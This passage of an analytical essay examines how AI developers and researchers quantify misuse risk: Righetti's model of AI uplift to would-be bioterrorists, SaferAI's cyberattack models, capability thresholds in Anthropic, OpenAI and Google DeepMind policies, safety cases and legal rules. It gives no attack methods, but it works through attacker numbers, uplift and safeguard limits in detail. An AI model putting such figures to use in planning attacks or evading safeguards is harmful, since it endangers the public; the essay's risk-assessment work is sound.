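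Intent has the weakest evidence of any factor, because past attacks provide little information about it. Righetti's figures imply that about one in three million PhDs and about one in 33 million science graduates make a serious attempt each year.

The 20% chance of an epidemic is the product of three guesses, rounded up from 16%. Righetti gives a 40% chance that a suitable virus is already known, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it, and an 80% chance that it then spreads widely. The guesses rely heavily on private conversations with experts, and Righetti withholds the details because they could help an attacker. That is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking this factor, and the method is partly meant to make such checks possible.

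The estimate of deaths comes from the record of natural epidemics and ranges from 100,000 to 10 million. Most of the sources Righetti compares imply an average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the averages to between 400,000 and 1.1 million. The averages therefore depend heavily on the largest epidemics, much as the average cyber loss in Biener and colleagues' data depended on one Chinese bank.

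### The baseline by hand

The baseline risk is the yearly risk that would exist without the AI system. Righetti estimates that about 22,000 PhDs, 100,000 science graduates and 49,000 others could both make a virus and overcome the practical obstacles. Multiplying each number by the matching rate of intent gives the yearly chance of an attack:

- PhDs: 22,000 × 0.3 per million = 0.66%
- science graduates: 100,000 × 0.03 per million = 0.30%
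- everyone else: 49,000 × 0.01 per million = 0.05%

The total chance of an attack is about 1% a year. If an attack has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.2%, or one in 500.

Righetti's own estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15%, the median result of a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. The median is the middle result. Leaving out the lowest and highest 5% of results gives the 90% credible interval, the range that Righetti believes contains the true value with 90% probability, which is 0.02% to 1.4%.

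The hand calculation comes out higher because "the central value" can mean either the median or the mean. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100. Its median is 10, but its mean is 37, because the 100 pulls the average up. If two such quantities are independent, their product has a median of 100 (10 × 10) and a mean of 1,369 (37 × 37). Someone who multiplies the mean of one by the median of the other gets 370, which is neither the median nor the mean of the product. For the sum, even using medians throughout gives the wrong median. The two medians add up to 20, but the median of the sum is 101, because at least one of the two quantities is 100 more often than not.

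Righetti's published figures seem to mix means and medians. The count of 100,000 science graduates has a range of 4,000 to 310,000. The geometric midpoint of that range is only about 35,000, so 100,000 looks like a mean. The rates of intent for the PhDs and the science graduates are at the midpoints of their ranges, as medians would be. The three counts also add up to 171,000 capable people, while the simulation's total is 89,000.

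Multiplying the percentages in the table directly gives smaller counts (19,500, 52,000 and 26,000) and a yearly chance of 0.15%, the same as in the simulation. This match is partly luck. The gap between 0.15% and 0.2% is trivial compared with a range whose top is 70 times its bottom, but the same confusion matters much more for deaths.

### Adding AI assistance

Righetti then supposes that an AI system passes two tests. In a randomised trial, access to the system enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make a virus of a specified difficulty within three months. In another trial, science graduates use the system to plan an attack, and security judges give the plans an average of 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored about 3.5 in an earlier study.

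Righetti raises estimated laboratory success from 1% to 11% for science graduates, from 20% to 40% for PhDs, and to 1% for everyone else. Righetti also doubles intent for everyone except the PhDs, reasoning that more people will try something once it looks feasible, but leaves operational success unchanged because two effects roughly cancel out. The system helps with planning, but the people who now get through the laboratory stage are less able on average than those who could do it unaided. The results assume no further safeguards.

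| | Without AI | With AI assistance |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

Eleven reviewers who put their own figures into the model reached broadly similar medians, although they had seen Righetti's first.

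Multiplying by hand gives nearly the same answer, about 1.1% a year, and shows where the increase comes from. PhDs account for roughly three-quarters of the baseline risk, but with AI assistance the total is much larger and science graduates account for about 60% of it.

By the hand calculation, a trial could support only part of the sevenfold increase. If laboratory success for science graduates rises to 11% and nothing else changes, the yearly chance of an epidemic roughly triples, from 0.15% to about 0.47%. The rest of the increase comes from Righetti's assumptions about PhDs, everyone else and intent, none of which the trial would measure. The doubling of intent alone accounts for about 40% of the final figure.

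Even a threefold increase may be too high an estimate. The trial lasts three months, and Righetti estimates that only 32% of would-be attackers would keep going that long. A gain of 10 percentage points among those people would add about three points across all science graduates, raising the baseline risk by about two-thirds. The gain would be larger if the AI system also helped people who would have given up sooner, or persuaded them to carry on.

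Righetti also varied the factors for science graduates. Raising only their laboratory success to 10% keeps the yearly toll below 10,000, and raising only their intent to one person per million keeps it below 33,000. Raising both pushes it above 100,000. A developer that tested only whether its system helps people in a laboratory could therefore miss most of the danger if the system also made more people want to try.

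In a more severe scenario, AI or some other technology also helps identify more dangerous viruses. Righetti raises the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic to 30% and the average deaths to 10 million, which brings the yearly toll to 52,000, with a range from 4,000 to 985,000.

### Whether 14,000 is a median or a mean

The 14,000 that Righetti calls "expected deaths" is almost certainly a median, although the term normally means an average over all the possibilities. The report's main chart shows its estimates as 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and a later passage describes the baseline of about 2,000 as the median. The baseline is also closer to what the report's inputs give when medians are used. A 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people on average gives 3,750 deaths a year, well above 2,000. But 2.5 million is roughly the mean of a lopsided range from 100,000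 to 10 million. The median of that range is about 1 million, which gives 1,500 deaths a year.

The mean can be estimated from the published range if the results roughly follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Call the spread of that curve σ. With the same 1.645 as in the actuaries' standard for claims, the published range gives:

σ = ln(305,000 / 1,200) / (2 × 1.645) ≈ 1.68

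mean = median × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 14,000 × 4.1 ≈ 58,000

The same calculation turns the baseline of 2,000 into a mean of about 8,000. AI assistance then adds about 50,000 deaths a year on average, compared with the 12,000 Righetti reports. Righetti values a life at about $8.75 million, an official American figure, which puts the added harm at roughly $100 billion a year. Using means raises that to about $435 billion.

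Suppose a safeguard would remove half of the added risk and cost society $100 billion a year in lost benefits from AI. It prevents about $50 billion of harm if we use medians, so it isn't worth having, but more than $200 billion if we use means, which is over twice its cost. Someone weighing costs against benefits should use the mean, for the same reason an insurer does. The car owner's median bill for accidents was zero, so an insurer that charged the median would soon go bankrupt.

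A cost-benefit decision needs the mean, which is about four times the headline figure and much harder to estimate. In a lognormal distribution this wide, about half of the mean comes from the worst 5% of possibilities, those with more than 305,000 deaths a year. Nobody has good evidence about that end of the range, and its shape depends largely on the choice of a lognormal curve.

### When the steps are not independent

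Multiplying the average success rates of two steps gives the right answer only if success at one step doesn't make success at the other more likely. In practice, the same people tend to be good at both. Suppose that 10 people in 100 are skilled and have an 80% chance at each of two steps, while the other 90 have a 2% chance at each. The average success rate is 9.8% at each step, so multiplying the averages suggests that about 1% of people would complete both. The true figure is 6.4%, and nearly all of those people would come from the skilled group.

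Several reviewers of an early draft raised this problem with Righetti. The operational success rates are supposed to apply only to people who have already succeeded in the laboratory, so Righetti raised them by judgement. Intent presents a similar difficulty, since people who expect to succeed are more likely to try. This is close to Brown and Cox's complaint that attackers decide based on what they know. Righetti therefore gives PhDs a higher rate of intent and doubles the rate for the other groups once AI makes success more likely. That is better than holding intent fixed, but there is no evidence that the right multiple is two, and it could as easily be one or ten.

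Errors in the estimates can also be correlated. Suppose each of six factors could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and the product will usually be within a factor of about 15 of the truth. If the analyst is too optimistic about all six by that much, the product will be off by a factor of 729. When a simulation draws each factor separately, the simulated errors mostly cancel, so its credible interval may be too narrow. A wider interval would also push the mean further above the median.

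### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and several of his co-authors work at SaferAI, a research organisation that wants AI developers to manage risk as the nuclear and aviation industries do. American aviation rules, for instance, require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose six steps that they think would work for cyberattacks, biological weapons and some other risks:

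1. Choose a set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate all of these for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.
4. Pick indicators of AI ability, such as scores on standard tests.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change at each level of ability.
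6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation into a range for yearly losses.

The four quantities in the second step are multiplied together, so modest increases in each can greatly increase yearly losses. If AI raised each by 50%, yearly losses would be about five times as high. The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of passing each of several steps, like Mueller's 20 hurdles. If AI raised the chance at each of five steps from 80% to 90%, the overall chance would rise from 33% to 59%.

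Murray and colleagues arrange the steps in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain quantities depend on which others. The chance of success at each step depends on whether the previous step succeeded and on how capable the AI system is. If an attacker can try two routes independently, with a 30% and a 20% chance of success, and needs only one to work, the combined chance of success is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 44%.

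The network accounts for some of the dependence between factors. A pessimistic expert will tend to give high figures throughout, so each run of the simulation takes all its values from a single expert. But the number of attackers in the model doesn't rise when attacks become more likely to succeed, although Murray and colleagues say one would expect it to. On this point their model is cruder than Righetti's, which includes a guess at the effect.

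### Nine kinds of cyberattack

For the cyber models, Murray and colleagues chose nine scenarios, ranging from invoice fraud against a company by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. They took the baseline figures from police and government agencies, security companies and press reports, and most of the figures date from before criminals used AI widely. A specialist reviewed each model. To test this kind of review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one reviewer, and someone who catches planted errors might still miss more plausible ones.

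The indicators are two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws that software companies had offered rewards for finding. The experts estimated how likely a group with full access to an AI system would be to get through a given step of the attack if a particular task were the hardest the system could reliably solve. Their estimates for five levels of difficulty give a curve from test score to risk, which analysts can use for systems that don't exist yet. Several of the scenarios depend on deception, but neither benchmark tests whether AI can deceive people.

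Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals steal and lock a victim's data and demand payment. Each gave up to 50 estimates with ranges, discussed them with the others and then revised them. This structured way of getting probabilities from specialists is called expert elicitation, and it can take months for a single scenario.

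For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different security specialists. They also ran it on the ransomware scenario to compare its estimates with those of the human experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by as much as 70%. If all three quantities in the risk model were 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the language model's.

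The comparison can't show whether the experts or their stand-in were right, because there is no true value to check against. The experts made mistakes too. One gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. Still, eight of the nine models depend on a stand-in that disagreed badly with human experts in the only comparison made, so it is safer to rely on those models for the direction of changes than for their size.

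In the models, expected losses were higher in seven of the nine scenarios when attackers had the best AI of October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. They were higher still with a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The amateur invoice fraud had the largest increase at the 2025 level, partly because AI already wrote convincing personal emails. The increases otherwise followed no clear pattern by attacker skill, so the models don't support the common view that AI mainly helps beginners. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. A developer that measured only the chance of success would miss increases in the number of attacks and the damage from each one.

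Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model's output gave the explanation that AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But the fall is also partly an artefact, because the language model often replaced lopsided baseline ranges, which included a small chance of very large values, with narrow, symmetrical ones. That cuts off the upper tail and lowers the mean, even if the best guess hardly changes.

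Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers get past all of an AI system's safeguards, and they don't model how defenders would respond, with or without AI. Both choices raise the estimates. But the researchers say their method probably understates the risk when a few extreme losses make up much of the total. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so they can't be assumed to cancel out.

### Why cyberattacks are easier to model

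Murray and colleagues started with cyberattacks because AI was already increasing the risk there and because the harm is easier to count. Cybercrime does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage a year, so there are past cases for most kinds of attack and for many of the individual steps. Analysts can also check their predictions against yearly losses. If a model predicts a tenfold increase and losses barely change, they have to revise it. One of the ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in attacks per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues expect security companies to notice a rise that large.

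The data are still poor compared with data on payment fraud. Calculating a success rate requires counts of both successful and failed attacks, but victims hide attacks to protect their reputations, and criminals don't publish their failures. AI systems and criminal methods are also changing together, which makes it hard to attribute a rise in attacks to any particular level of AI ability. To get a cleaner test, Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before researchers run trials of AI assistance, then compare them with the results.

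No epidemic of the kind Righetti models has happened, and that is the only real-world check on estimates of the risk. It rules out only high estimates. If the yearly chance were 0.15%, Righetti's baseline, there would be a 96% chance of going 30 years without such an epidemic. If it were 1%, nearly seven times higher, the chance would still be 74%. Thirty years without an epidemic are therefore only weak evidence for the baseline over the higher figure.

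## The case for capability limits instead of probabilities

Developers may not be able to get a reliable probability from the record of epidemics until the disaster has already happened. Most large developers set limits on capabilities instead. They promise stronger safeguards once a system reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold, much as a pharmacist locks up opioids without calculating the yearly chance of a burglary.

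The big developers set nearly the same capability limit for biology. A briefing from an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, compares the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025. The common test is whether a system significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources they have.

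### Why developers measure ability

A developer can test before release whether its system crosses a capability threshold. Estimating the probability of an attack also requires judging what strangers intend, which the developer can't test. Righetti, for example, had to guess how far AI would increase people's willingness to attack.

Thresholds also avoid the self-defeating forecasts that Brown and Cox described, since terrorists can't change how much a system helped a group of volunteers last month. (They can still look for gaps in the safeguards, so their ability to adapt matters again at that stage.)

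People who disagree about the probability of an attack may still agree about what an AI system can do. The two specialists who put the yearly chance at 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 could watch the same trial and agree on whether the system had helped.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most severe risks, notes that new kinds of severe harm may call for significant safeguards before any such harm has occurred.

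The drawback of capability limits is that capability is only one part of risk. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that information alone may not be enough for an attacker to overcome the practical obstacles. It therefore recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when to investigate further or add safeguards.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for help to novices and one for help to experts. OpenAI has a similar pair, called High and Critical.

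| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Novice threshold | The system significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | The system gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats |
| Response | Filters on what users ask and receive, vetting of users who need exemptions, regular attempts to defeat the safeguards, and tighter security | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before outside release |
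| Expert threshold | The system lets a well-funded team develop a new weapon, potentially as harmful as COVID-19 or worse, without a world-leading specialist | The system enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the technical work on certain threats without a person |
| Response | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses, and advice to governments on detection and response | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

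According to the Frontier Model Forum in May 2025, a model reached Google DeepMind's threshold if it gave an attacker with few resources significant help with scientific procedures, enough to cause "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event".

The responses are less binding than the word "threshold" suggests. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones carry on, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. That describes the problem fairly, but under the new policy, crossing a threshold no longer commits the company to everything it thinks safety requires.

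*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also revising its Preparedness Framework after a model called Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached that threshold, making it the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in any category. Under the 2025 wording, OpenAI has to stop development only until it has specified safeguards that it considers adequate, so the length of any halt depends partly on how fast the company can write its own standard.

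### What counts as evidence

No single test can settle whether a system has crossed a biological threshold. The Frontier Model Forum advises combining several kinds of evidence, such as standard question sets, attempts by specialists to get dangerous help from the system, and trials that compare novices with and without it. The Forum admits that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 that explains how the company complies with AI laws, adds two rules for interpreting the results. OpenAI treats any one measurement as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. And when OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it may act as though the model has. For example, it applied the High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a system that carries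 out tasks on a computer, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Requiring safeguards until a firm can rule out a dangerous capability is sensible when a missed danger would do far more harm than an unnecessary safeguard. But it means that a lack of evidence that a model is safe triggers the safeguards, rather than evidence that it is dangerous. Anthropic (2026) describes the difficulty this can create with a different threshold, for models that can automate AI research. The company wrote in February that ruling out that a model had crossed this threshold increasingly relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

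None of these thresholds includes a probability of misuse. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, but its framework gives no figure. Anthropic says the Risk Reports it now publishes every three to six months "quantify risk". Its policy, however, requires only an analysis of the risk left after safeguards and an explanation of whether the benefits justify it, and the company could write both without giving a percentage.

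OpenAI also has two definitions of severe harm. In the Preparedness Framework, it means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In the Frontier Governance Framework, it includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Yet the biological thresholds in the two documents are almost identical in wording. OpenAI wrote the documents for different purposes, and the same threshold could conceivably suit both. But if the company had calculated how much capability was tolerable for a given amount of harm, a dollar figure more than a hundred times lower should have led to a different threshold.

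### Safety cases

Developers can use a threshold to decide when they need safeguards, but not to judge whether those safeguards are good enough. For that, they have borrowed the safety case from industries such as nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Anthropic similarly recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that small groups won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

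A safety case about misuse might claim that the filters stop nearly all dangerous requests, that people who get past them lose access quickly, and that thieves can't copy the model and run it without filters. Each claim would need its own evidence, and a reviewer could challenge any of them.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, described safety cases as an aspiration. The company doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each more capable generation of models behaves in new and complicated ways. The paper covers training, where the main worry is what the model itself might do. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and a safety review at each stage from research to staff use to public release. The company treats misuse as a risk of public release,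 where it relies on blocking and monitoring.

Safety cases still involve probabilities. Murray and colleagues point out that high confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every claim supporting it. If an argument needs ten independent claims to be true and a reviewer is 99% sure of each, the reviewer should be only about 90% sure of them all. Raising that to 99% would take 99.9% confidence in each claim. Very few claims about how strangers will respond to a safeguard warrant that much confidence.

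### The judgement inside every threshold

Critics say that capability thresholds still depend on a judgment about risk, even if nobody has calculated a probability. A pharmacist who locks up opioids but leaves cough sweets on an open shelf makes a similar judgment about what thieves want, how much damage they could do and how much trouble a lock causes. If no novice would ever attempt an attack, a threshold based on what a model could help novices do would only get in the way of students and biologists, so setting one assumes that enough people might try.

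The wording of the thresholds hides these assumptions. Every policy in the Frontier Model Forum's comparison depends on a word like "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum concedes that each developer must define it. One company could take "significant" to mean an uplift of two percentage points and another twenty, and both would be following their policies. American intelligence officers had the same trouble with "a serious possibility" in 1951. Murray and colleagues add that a prediction phrased this way is very hard to prove wrong, so the developer learns little from what happens next. They also warn that several abilities, each below its own threshold, could be dangerous together.

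Defenders of thresholds reasonably reply that a rough judgement is often enough. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and would halve the chance of an attack that does $50 billion of damage. It pays for itself if the yearly chance of that attack is above 1 in 500. A developer that is confident the chance is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 200 can install the safeguard without settling on an exact figure. But the specialist who said 1 in 100,000 would still object. Thresholds avoid the need for a number only when all the credible estimates lead to the same decision, which happens more often with cheap filters than with a long delay to a valuable product.

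Developers also disagree about what to compare a system with. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 for its novice threshold, while Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 for its expert threshold. A fixed year keeps the standard from drifting as systems improve, but the comparison becomes less informative over time because every new system will eventually be far better than the tools of 2021. If developers instead compare a system with whatever is available today, each can say that its release adds little because competitors already offer the same help. Anthropic's policy allows this reasoning, but its board has to approve the Risk Report when the reasoning plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

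### Using risk to set the threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose a compromise. A developer would first set a limit on risk, expressed as a likelihood and severity of harm. It would then use a risk model to set a capability threshold at the level where the system would exceed that limit. Day-to-day decisions would rest mainly on the capability threshold, because the developer can test whether a system has reached it.

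One benefit is consistency, because a developer that sets its biological and cyber thresholds separately may accept a hundred times more expected harm in one area than in the other without noticing. Stating a limit in advance also makes it harder for the developer to decide, once a profitable model is ready, that whatever risk it carries must be acceptable.

But the limit gives the developer a reason to produce low estimates, which is easy to do when every input is uncertain. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, so that none of them controls the total, or having regulators check the results. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit, because the public bears the risk.

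Because the estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want them to inform decisions without determining them. A developer that exceeds a risk limit might have to notify its board or pay for outside tests. A developer could also keep a capability threshold that is too lax according to its own risk model, if the capability is very beneficial or the developer has good reason to distrust the estimate. This flexibility is hard to avoid at present, but it weakens the proposal, because a developer under commercial pressure will nearly always have some reason to distrust the estimate.

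### From tolerated deaths to permitted uplift

Koessler and colleagues don't work through a biological example, but Righetti's figures make one possible, given a risk tolerance to start from. Many regulators limit an individual's yearly risk of death from a hazardous activity to one in a million. Applied to 8 billion people, that limit allows 8,000 expected deaths a year. Regulators never meant the limit for this purpose, and 8,000 deaths may strike many people as far too high, but the example shows how the conversion works.

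Take only Righetti's 20 million science graduates, and call the rise in their chance of laboratory success u. The other factors keep Righetti's values without AI, in the order practical obstacles, intent, chance of an epidemic and average deaths:

added deaths per year = 20 million × u × 0.26 × 0.03 per million × 0.2 × 2.5 million = 78,000 × u

Each percentage point of uplift therefore adds 780 expected deaths a year, and the tolerance of 8,000 permits an uplift of about 10 points. A system with 50 points of uplift would add 39,000 deaths, so its safeguards would have to keep that help from about four in five would-be attackers. Koessler and colleagues want this kind of answer because it gives the developer both a capability limit and a standard for its safeguards.

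The permitted uplift depends heavily on the inputs a developer knows least about. If ten times as many capable people would make an attempt, it would fall to one point. If a tenth as many would, even a system that let every science graduate succeed in the laboratory would stay within the tolerance. If the system also doubled the number willing to try, the limit would be 4.6 points.

The choice of tolerance matters just as much. In the survey of other industries that Koessler and colleagues cite, limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people vary enormously. For the transport of dangerous substances, British regulators considered a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 unacceptable and 1 in a million acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss considered 1 in a billion unacceptable and 1 in 100 billion acceptable. In the biological example, each point of uplift adds about a 1 in 3,200 yearly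 chance of an epidemic, which would typically kill far more than 1,000 people. Even the loosest of these four limits, 1 in 10,000, would permit only about a third of a point.

A limit that strict makes capability thresholds much less practical. A trial needs fewer than 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 11%, but about 17,500 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.32%. A developer couldn't run a trial that large to find out whether its system had exceeded the stricter limit.

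The tolerance could apply to each developer or to all of them together. If five developers split the 8,000 deaths equally, each could allow about two points of uplift. But the same attackers could use any of the five systems and would presumably choose the most helpful one whose safeguards they could get past, so the total depends more on the weakest safeguards than on the sum of everyone's uplift. If each developer counts only the uplift its system adds beyond what its competitors' systems already provide, Koessler and colleagues warn, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

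### What the law requires

European law comes closest to asking for a probability. Koessler and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires measures against the most serious risks from general-purpose AI to take both severity and probability into account. In July 2025, the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a voluntary way of complying. Developers who sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each such risk. They may give a numerical range, but a verbal score such as "moderate" is enough. They also agree to define tiers of risk by model capabilities, to which they may add risk estimates, so capability thresholds remain central.

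California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include expert-level help with a biological weapon. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. The definition gives exact figures for deaths and dollars but describes likelihood only as "foreseeable" and "material".

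The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, set a higher casualty threshold than California's law. It covered harms involving at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after she and legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely. Like California, New York requires developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risk but doesn't require them to state a probability.

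Further rules may well be based on capabilities too, since OpenAI is asking Congress for mandatory national rules of that kind. A developer can already meet the European duty to estimate risk by giving a one-word rating. If one company rates its biological risk "moderate" and another rates its own "low", a regulator can't tell from those ratings whether the companies disagree about the danger or just use the words differently.

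## What past attacks and expert judgement can establish

A regulator could ask both companies for a percentage instead, but it would then need a way to check the answer. Banks check their fraud forecasts against a steady supply of new cases. Nobody has started an epidemic of the kind Righetti models, so any check has to rely on the years without one, on attacks of other kinds, or on the forecasters' record on other questions.

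### What quiet years rule out

Suppose an attack has the same small chance r in every year, and the years are independent. The chance of getting through n years without an attack is then about e^(−r × n). Statisticians find the highest rate that is still plausible by setting this chance to 5%:

e^(−r × n) = 0.05, so r = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 50 years without an attack, the upper bound on the annual rate of attacks is 6%. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one attack in those 50 years would have been more than 95%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 years without an attack, and lowering it to Righetti's baseline of 0.15% takes 2,000.

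To get a best guess from quiet years, rather than an upper bound, an analyst has to start from some assumption. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the outset, which leads to an estimate of 1 / (n + 2) after n quiet years, or about 1.9% a year after 50. The statistician Harold Jeffreys's standard starting point gives about 1%. Both estimates are more than six times Righetti's baseline, but neither uses any information about biology. The formulas would give the same figures for any other event that had not happened in 50 years.

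Thirty quiet years hardly separate Righetti's baseline from a rate of 1% a year, and a century does little better. The chance of a quiet century is 86% at 0.15% a year and 37% at 1%. A quiet century therefore favours the lower rate by only 2.3 to 1, and someone who began with no preference between the two would end up about 70% confident in the lower one. Odds of 20 to 1 would take about 350 years:

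e^((0.01 − 0.0015) × n) = 20, so n ≈ 350

In Righetti's main scenario, AI raises the risk from 0.15% to 1.05%. Detecting that rise from the record of attacks would take almost as long. A single attack would be far more informative, since one in the next 30 years would favour a risk of 1% over 0.15% by about 5 to 1.

Even these figures overstate what the record can establish, because they assume that the rate never changes. The laboratory methods in Righetti's model were unavailable for much of the past 50 years, and nobody had an AI system to help. If only the last 15 years resemble the present, the upper bound rises to 20% a year.

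### Extrapolating from smaller attacks

Engineers who design flood defences can't wait for a thousand-year flood, so they measure smaller floods and extrapolate. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, did the same for terrorism, using a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. They wanted to know whether the attack on New York on September 11, 2001 was a freak event, since it killed more than five times as many people as any other attack in the data.

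The sizes of terrorist attacks have a heavy tail, meaning extremely large attacks are rare but much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Clauset and Woodard modelled only the attacks that killed at least ten people, roughly 8% of the total. A power-law curve fits these attacks well. Under this model, about one in 25 attacks that kill at least ten people kills at least 100, and about one in 25 of those kills at least 1,000.

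They removed September 11 from the data, fitted the curve to 10,000 random resamples of the remaining attacks, and averaged the results. Each deadly attack had about a 1 in 37,000 chance of killing at least 2,749 people, the reported toll in New York. Over the whole period, the chance of at least one such attack was:

1 − (1 − 1/37,000)^13,274 ≈ 30%

But other curves fit the data about equally well. A lognormal curve, which falls away faster at the extreme end, gives a chance of 1 in 111,000 per attack and 11% over the period. Letting the computer choose where the tail begins, instead of fixing it at ten deaths, raises the power-law figure to 35%. Clauset and Woodard therefore report a range of 11% to 35%. Data that stop in 1998 give a similar answer, so a statistician could have seen before September 11 that an attack of that size was a realistic possibility. This supports extrapolation,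 although Clauset and Woodard made the calculation with hindsight.

The estimate also depends on how the analyst groups the attacks. International attacks made up 12% of the database but had a much heavier tail, and analysing them alone gave a 48% chance of an attack as large as September 11. That is inconsistent with the 30% estimate for all attacks, because the chance for all attacks can't be lower than the chance for some of them. When Clauset and Woodard split the data by type of weapon, the combined estimate was 56%.

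They also made forecasts for 2012 to 2021. If the world continued to have about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the chance of another one as large as September 11 was between 19% and 46%, depending on the curve. With 400 attacks a year it was 4% to 12%, and with 10,000 it was 64% to 94%. No attack on that scale happened. That is evidence against the 94% forecast, but it does little to show which of the other forecasts was better, since even at 46%, a decade without such an attack was more likely than not.

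All of this assumes that the size of each attack is a random draw from one unchanging distribution. In *Editorial*, a note introducing the paper and its critics, Paddock (2013) reports that other statisticians questioned both this assumption and the modelling of extreme events. Clauset and Woodard agree that it would be foolish to believe the assumption strictly, but think it holds well enough for the whole world over several decades. They have some evidence, since the share of deadly attacks that killed at least ten people stayed close to 8% between 1999 and 2006, even though the number of deadly attacks rose about twentyfold, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

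The power law fitted to past attacks is a poor guide to the risk of epidemics, because nearly all the attacks in the database involved conventional weapons, and a bomb doesn't spread from person to person. At the average pace of attacks from 1968 to 2007, extending the curve to Righetti's cut-off of 10,000 deaths gives a yearly chance of about 0.15%, which matches Righetti's baseline only by coincidence. At 2,000 attacks a year, the same curve gives about 0.9%, although more bombings in Iraq are not evidence of how many people could make a virus. Clauset and Woodard note that chemical and biological attacks can be very large but have so far been rare at every size, so there is little data to fit a separate curve to.

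### How many people would try

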